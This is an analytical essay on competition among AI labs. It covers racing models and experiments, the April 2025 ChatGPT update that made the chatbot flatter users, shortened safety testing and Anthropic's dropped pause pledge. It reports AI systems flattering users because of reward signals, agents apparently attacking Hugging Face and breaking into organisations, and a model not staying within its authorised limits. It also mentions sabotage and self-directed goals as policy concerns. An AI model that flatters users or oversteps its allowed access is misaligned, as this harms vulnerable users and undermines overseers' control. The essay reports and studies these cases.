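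The firms can also delay so long that they no longer want to hold back. In the example with the 7 per cent hazard, two level firms will wait up to about 20 months for safety to catch up. If it would take longer, they prefer to race on, because waiting would mean giving up growth while still being exposed to the danger.

The gap between the cutoffs depends on how much of each firm's gain comes at the other's expense. If a year of progress lowered the rival's profit by 18 per cent instead of 10, the lower cutoff would fall to 1 per cent and the upper one would stay at 10. Firms that mostly take customers from each other can therefore agree to hold back at much lower hazards, but they need to trust each other over a wider range of hazards.

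### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that follows the threshold gives up less growth. With the 7 per cent hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at more than 65 per cent of full speed.

That result requires the hazard to jump to 7 per cent as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold. As g approaches full speed, the gain and the danger from racing shrink in the same proportion, so the trade-off between them hardly changes. Racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g gets to full speed, although better safety research would still make it less deadly.

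### What rivals can see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Real labs train and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by letting each firm see only what its rival has deployed, after a fixed lag. Both firms pace their development, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other going faster.

A firm that cheats can now build a lead for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival then races as threatened, but the cheat keeps its lead. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but in the middle range of hazards it survives only if the lag is short enough. The lag the firms can tolerate shrinks as the hazard falls, so secrecy does the most damage when they have only a weak reason to hold back. With the invented numbers above, they can tolerate a lag of 4.7 years if the hazard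 is 7 per cent, about 2 years at 6 per cent, about 1 year at 5.5 per cent and none at 5 per cent. If profits, discounting and hazard all moved five times as fast, these lags would be a fifth as long.

A firm can thus gain by letting its rivals see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator in a lab to follow its internal progress, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The evaluator would have to tell rivals what it found, since a confidential report to the lab's own board would not shorten the lag.

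The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises above it. Nobody can measure either of these for real AI systems, so an evaluator could not supply all the information the model requires.

### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished as a journal article in 2016) came to a nearly opposite conclusion about openness, finding that the danger can rise as teams learn more about each other. In its model, each team starts with a capability x and gives up an amount s of it for safety. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

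Suppose a team has a capability of 0.9 and its rival takes no precautions. If the rival's capability is 0.3, the team can put almost 0.6 into safety and still be sure of winning, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival's capability is 0.85, the team can be sure of winning only if it puts less than 0.05 into safety, and the chance of disaster is above 95 per cent. A team therefore becomes more careful when it learns that its rival is weak and reckless when it learns that its rival is close. In this model, the second effect is larger if the teams are hostile enough. *Racing to the precipice* finds that hostility and additional teams can also raise the danger directly, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

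In this model the smallest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022; a draft of work published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) replaces that rule with one in which a lead only improves a team's chances. When a small lead barely changes those chances, cutting corners gains a team little, and teams that know they are far apart compete less. Open information then usually makes the race safer. The earlier result holds only when a small lead nearly decides who wins.

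Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because teams that are behind take fewer precautions and partly because each team can rely on the other's.

In their historical example, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay while the scientists did more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

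These models disagree about openness partly because they involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning a rival's strength only tells them how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so seeing a rival's progress lets them punish cheating. If an evaluator announced that two labs were level, they could speed up if neither expected restraint, or be reassured if both had promised it. It would therefore be safer for labs to agree on a pace before publishing who is ahead.

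### People in a race for two pounds

All of this assumes that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

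Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The probability was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The rules imply these average earnings for one player in a nine-round game:

| Points earned by the first player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
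|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, the game would be a stag hunt at the two higher risks. But a player can also choose Unsafe just once. As in Armstrong's model, a small lead wins the whole prize, and here half a step is enough. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe once earns 99 points instead of 59.

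Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups.

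The group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation and barely significant (p = 0.049). It may also reflect differences in nationality, since 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex and allow for dependence within pairs.

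In analyses that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. However, the type of regression they had registered in advance accounts for some pairs being more reckless throughout. With that type, the effect is about half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due to reckless players being paired by chance.

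The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048. This result appears only in the regression that also controls for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In the simplest regression that includes position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment does not establish the claim, but it is a reasonable hypothesis to test in the next one.

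The experiment also does not show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody faced the shared disaster that gives Fudenberg and Koh's firms their reason to hold back.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Each played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time. The rates for three Google Gemini models were between 73 and 83 per cent. Human players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

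The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 per cent of the time at every level. When the researchers compared the games with eleven recurring patterns of play, the human players showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the human players, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

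Instructions that described the model's character as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices (−0.015).

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game and its payoffs, because they were not tested on it. The researchers instead put 685 test questions to a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got the expected payoff right only 17 per cent of the time. Changing the story around the game also shifted this model's behaviour by as much as 34 percentage points.

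Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Changing the number of players also changed the points on offer in each round, so these figures cannot show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

### How much this tells us about companies

Someone who gambles with £2 in a twenty-minute study may be more careful with a company, or less careful if the prize is enormous. Executives answer to boards, investors and regulators. They can talk to each other in public, they compete against the same rivals for years, and a reputation for breaking promises may hurt them later. The participants played about nine rounds against an anonymous stranger. But they saw each of their rival's choices as soon as the round ended, which AI labs cannot do.

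The language models are worse stand-ins for executives, since a sentence in the prompt can move them from choosing mostly Safe to mostly Unsafe. Their results would matter more if companies began letting AI agents decide the pace of development.

The tendency to answer an Unsafe choice with another is the human result most likely to carry over, because it agrees with many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It could help firms hold back, since Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on firms believing that a rival will retaliate, and the experiment suggests that people do retaliate. But it could also start a race that neither player wanted, if one retaliates after misreading the other's move. An experiment with a shared disaster, a delay before players see each other's moves and a comparison group without rivals would come much closer to testing whether labs can hold back on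 their own.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think that nobody can stop the AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma. One objection is that a player who expects a catastrophe has no reason to race alone. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that whoever builds the most advanced AI causes one. If the rival holds back, going ahead alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player whose rival holds back does best to hold back too at any risk above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

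Above that level the game is a stag hunt. Even a strong fear of losing to a rival does not turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma, because that fear matters only if the rival goes ahead. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing, as long as they see each other's progress at once. If they see it only after a long lag, something like the prisoner's dilemma returns in the middle range of hazards, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. So which game the labs are playing depends partly on how well they can see each other's progress.

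The usual reply, as with the two earlier games, is that labs disagree about the danger, and a single lab that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lab that estimates the risk at 2 per cent will go ahead whatever its rival does, and a rival that estimates it at 20 per cent is then better off competing.

Labs may fail to hold back even if they all think the risk is above the critical level, because they don't know what the others think. The lower a lab puts the risk, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back before it should do so itself. Suppose two labs would have equal chances in a race and the loser simply misses out on the prize. A lab that puts the risk at 20 per cent should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 29 per cent likely to do the same. A lab that puts the risk at 12 per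 cent should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 69 per cent likely to.

The value of winning also differs between people. An executive who hopes advanced AI will cure the diseases of old age in time to save his own life may accept a risk that a younger colleague would refuse. People with a lot to gain from building AI may also find it easier to believe the risk is small.

If a lab's leaders put the risk at 2 per cent, inspections and promises will not stop them from racing. They would stop only if they saw evidence that raised their estimate, or if someone made racing less profitable.

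## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and other launches under pressure

The players in the experiments knew the odds, but a company about to launch a product has to guess them, and outsiders rarely learn how. One exception is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch and then published two accounts of the mistake, and journalists interviewed many current and former employees. The case shows how a company with safety tests and worried staff can still release a bad product, though the evidence that competition caused the mistake is weaker.

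### From training to launch

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

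Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These scores are invented, but a user did put the café to ChatGPT as a joke, and it replied that the idea "has potential".)

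OpenAI often tests changes separately before combining them. In the example, two new signals that both favour flattery could each have a weight of 20 per cent and do no harm alone, yet together be enough to make the model favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

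The finished update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It released the update on 24 and 25 April.

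Four unnamed OpenAI employees told The New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is based on more than 40 interviews and attributes the objections to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the team had already identified the problem that OpenAI says it missed. Both accounts agree that people inside the company had doubts and that OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

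### How approval outweighed the testers

A large A/B test can detect tiny improvements. Suppose that 500,000 people try the new version and another 500,000 keep the old one, and that 60.5 per cent of the first group return the next day, compared with 60 per cent of the second. The odds of a difference that large arising by chance are less than one in a million. A manager can easily present that result to colleagues. An impression that the model "feels off" is harder to present because it has no margin of error, and nobody can say how far off a model has to feel before the launch should stop.

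The same test can miss serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350 people in a group of 500,000. If the new version doubled that number and all 350 additional people stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, much less than the half-point gain. If they came back more often instead, the new version's test results would improve.

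That second possibility is realistic. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT's effects on users and found that people who used it for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is a correlation, so it may be that lonely or distressed people use the chatbot more. Either way, a high return rate is poor evidence that users are doing well.

OpenAI's rules also gave little weight to the testers' doubts. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of subjective warnings alone. It launched the update and later called that decision wrong. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post (2025), considered the decision the biggest mistake in the affair.

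It would have been better to ask whether the testers' doubts justified a short delay to check them. If the check is certain to find any real problem, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the testers are right, multiplied by the damage from a bad launch, is greater than the loss from delaying. If the damage would be 20 times that loss, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a suitable check was feasible.

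Competition could raise c, the cost of delay. If a rival is about to release a better chatbot and c quadruples, the testers need to be at least 20 per cent likely to be right to justify waiting. But OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in either of its accounts, and a company without competitors might also have pursued the higher return rate.

### An incomplete rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release.

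In its second account, OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, consider trials with volunteers, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

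Returning to the March version did not solve the problem, because that version also flattered people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

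The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and a list of cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The cases still suggest that the March version and the months before GPT-5 deserve more attention than the April update.

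### Shortened tests and late reports

GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 was also hurried, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. An unnamed source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three unnamed people said the safety team felt pressed to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company's leaders had already fixed the launch date. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesperson conceded the launch had been stressful. These reports don't establish why the leaders chose that date or whether the tests missed anything.

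In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time.

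The number of testing days is weak evidence by itself, because automation could make a few days in 2025 as useful as several weeks in 2023. The reporting on what OpenAI tested is more informative. Testers can estimate how dangerous a model could become by giving it extra training on a subject such as biology and then measuring what it can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no common standard requires such tests. Sources also complained that the company tested unfinished versions of models, which OpenAI said were nearly identical to the final ones.

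METR, an outside tester, has publicly confirmed a similar arrangement, stating that it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's own staff may have had longer to test it.

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report for every major release more powerful than existing models. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 before publishing the report. It said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

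Google published a six-page safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's statement that it was "inaccurate" to accuse the company of breaking its promises. Google still called the model a preview and said that a fuller report would follow the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said the delay and the missing results suggested that Google had not finished testing, or that it had finished but now published results only when a model reached all its users. No public information shows which explanation is right.

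xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. The launch came a day after an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler", an episode that Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) says nobody mentioned in the hour-long demonstration. xAI did not answer questions about a report from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting reckless.

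xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Its main concern is biology. On a test of practical virology, one version of Grok 4 answered 60 per cent of questions correctly and another 71 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. The card says that xAI installed filters against requests for help with biological weapons and considers the overall risk low. It does not say when xAI ran the tests or switched on the filters. The company may have had both in place at launch, but for six weeks its customers and competitors had little way of knowing.

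Until a late report appears, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lab did careful work, careless work or none. That uncertainty is dangerous if the labs are in a stag hunt. Competitors see the launch immediately but can't see how careful the lab was, so they may assume the worst and rush their own launches.

### The delays of 2026

By contrast, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the release of a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after some of the models broke into real organisations. Both decisions came after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

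OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes a two-week halt to the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

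These decisions show that competition does not always make a lab press on, but they are compatible with the models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm will slow down even while its rival races if the hazard is high enough. A two-week pause would also sacrifice little, reducing a lab's odds of beating a given rival by only about 3 per cent on Gan's assumptions about timing. Shelving a finished product is probably a bigger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that a company will put safety ahead of revenue.

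Staged access further reduces what a company loses by being cautious. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. It reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company could sell most of the product while restricting the part most likely to harm outsiders. Staged access would not have worked for sycophancy, which affected ordinary customers' everyday conversations.

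OpenAI also had written danger levels for cyber capabilities, and Astra reached the highest one. A manager who wanted to delay Astra could point to a threshold, which the testers in April 2025 could not do. Measurement may therefore explain the contrast between the two decisions as much as competition does. Fear of lawsuits and regulation after a public attack may also have contributed.

### Did competition cause the haste?

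The most direct evidence that rivals influenced OpenAI comes from October 2025, six months after the flattering update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" and written that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's revised safety policy of April 2025 also let the company consider a rival's release of a similar model when deciding whether to ship a dangerous one.

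The link between competition and these launches is mostly inferred. Unnamed sources connected o3's short testing to rivals, and Bankston, an outside observer, blamed a "competitive rush" for the late reports. Companies may also hurry launches because investors want growth, or because they believe they learn more from real users than from another month of tests. In Choi and colleagues' model, even a firm without rivals releases too early if it pays for too little of the harm it causes.

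To separate these causes, it would help to know each lab's planned and actual launch dates, the staff hours and computing power it spent on tests, and the flaws it found before and after release. Suppose a lab tests for 10 days when it expects a rival to launch within a month and for 20 days otherwise. Competition might explain the difference, but the launches might also have coincided because new chips allowed both labs to finish their models at the same time. It would be more informative if a rival unexpectedly postponed its launch and the lab then added a week of testing, because competition would then be the likely reason the lab had planned a shorter test.

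No lab publishes data on how often it cuts corners, and the public cases can't show this because they aren't a representative sample. Unhappy employees leak stories about rushed launches, but when a manager quietly postpones a launch, the public doesn't hear about it. The delays of 2026 are biased the other way, because companies announced most of them and benefit from looking careful.

### Customers and reputation

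Users in the A/B test liked the flattering update, but after its full release the most vocal users complained immediately, which led OpenAI to reverse it within days. People may enjoy a single flattering answer and still object when they see screenshots of a chatbot praising everyone. A trial that collects ratings one answer at a time would miss that reaction.

Other customers wanted the flattery back, and some found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model daily. Even a small group can protest loudly, and this one may include some of the people the model harmed.

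In this case, the people at risk were mainly customers rather than outsiders. Customers can leave a product that is obviously bad, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a genius will not see the flattery as a reason to leave, and may recommend the product to friends. Courts can hold companies liable for some of this harm, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025.

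Concern for its reputation may have helped push xAI to publish safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September after the criticism of Grok 4, stated that the company had evaluated the model's behaviour before release. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day that model launched. However, xAI sells in Europe, where rules requiring safety evaluations of the most powerful models were due to take effect in 2025, so the company may have been responding to the law as much as to its critics.

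## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was dropped

The companies that delayed models in 2026 decided to do so when a problem appeared, whereas Anthropic had tried to make that decision in advance. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) for catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon, or a model causing large-scale destruction by acting on its own. The policy's best-known promise was that Anthropic would stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if its competitors carried on.

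### The promise and its escape clause

The policy committed Anthropic to having matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Those safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model from theft by anyone other than a state. A model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would probably need ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

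Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 under this rule.

The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and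 many people believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause whatever its rivals did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop states from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry.

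Two new kinds of document are meant to keep pressure on the company. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search those records for signs of sabotage. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. By April 2026, it had reported meeting two of them (Anthropic, 2026). One was to launch research projects on unconventional ways to secure its models, which is much easier than securing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

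In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It may argue that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. In February, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and the company had removed important information from the public version. A "highly capable" model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Since late April, Anthropic must also arrange an outside review, public or private, if the Trust asks for one.

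The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Suppose the safeguards will take nine months, and the nearest rival is careless and six months behind. If six months counts as a significant lead, Anthropic must wait at first, but it may go ahead at least three months before the safeguards are ready.

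In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before going ahead. A single careless competitor releases it from this duty. If each of four competitors had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others, the chance of all four meeting it would be only 41 per cent.

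Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, which the 2023 pledge was supposed to avoid.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because of a coordination failure. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and Anthropic said that if it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

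Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements at all. Its leaders thought it might well need to protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

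The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to find its models dangerous, because it would have to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

Two weeks before it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, a model with this ability would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to show it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher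 one for automated research. Anthropic continued to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but crossing the old threshold no longer required it to show that the risk was acceptable.

### Would a pause make things worse?

Whether it is better for a careful lab to stay in the race depends on how its rivals would respond if it stopped. Let c be the risk the lab adds by continuing, r the risk from all its rivals, and k the fraction by which r rises if the lab stops. Stopping reduces total risk if c is greater than k × r.

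Suppose the careful lab adds 2 percentage points of risk and its rivals add 12. If the careful lab stops, its 2 points disappear, so total risk increases only if the rivals' risk rises by more than a sixth. If the lab is less careful than it believes and actually adds 4 points, the rivals' risk would have to rise by more than a third.

Nobody has measured k, and the evidence is mixed. Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and some companies now use biological-weapons filters like those Anthropic built to meet ASL-3. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such a policy. But these measures slow a company down very little. Karnofsky himself does not believe that such a policy would make any frontier lab slow down significantly on its own.

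A careful lab also adds to the competition. In Gan's model, a third lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent, and a careful lab's research and example would have to offset a similar increase. Strong restraint by one of the three labs lowers the probability to 57 per cent, which contradicts Kaplan's claim that stopping would help nobody. But Gan's labs differ only in speed, so the model can't show what happens when the most careful lab drops back.

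Anthropic's argument is much stronger against the long pause that Karnofsky feared than against a short one. A lab that pauses for a few weeks can keep selling its existing models and studying their safety, and it will still be near the frontier afterwards. If it paused for several years, it could lose its customers, its researchers and its access to the most capable models.

Even if the argument is right for each lab, it can lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose four identical labs each add 3 points of risk, for a total of 12. If one stops, the other three rush to take its customers, and their risk rises to 4.2 points each, or 12.6 in total. Each lab is right that stopping alone would make things worse, but if all four stopped, the risk would be zero. The argument therefore supports looking for a way to stop together as much as it supports not stopping alone.

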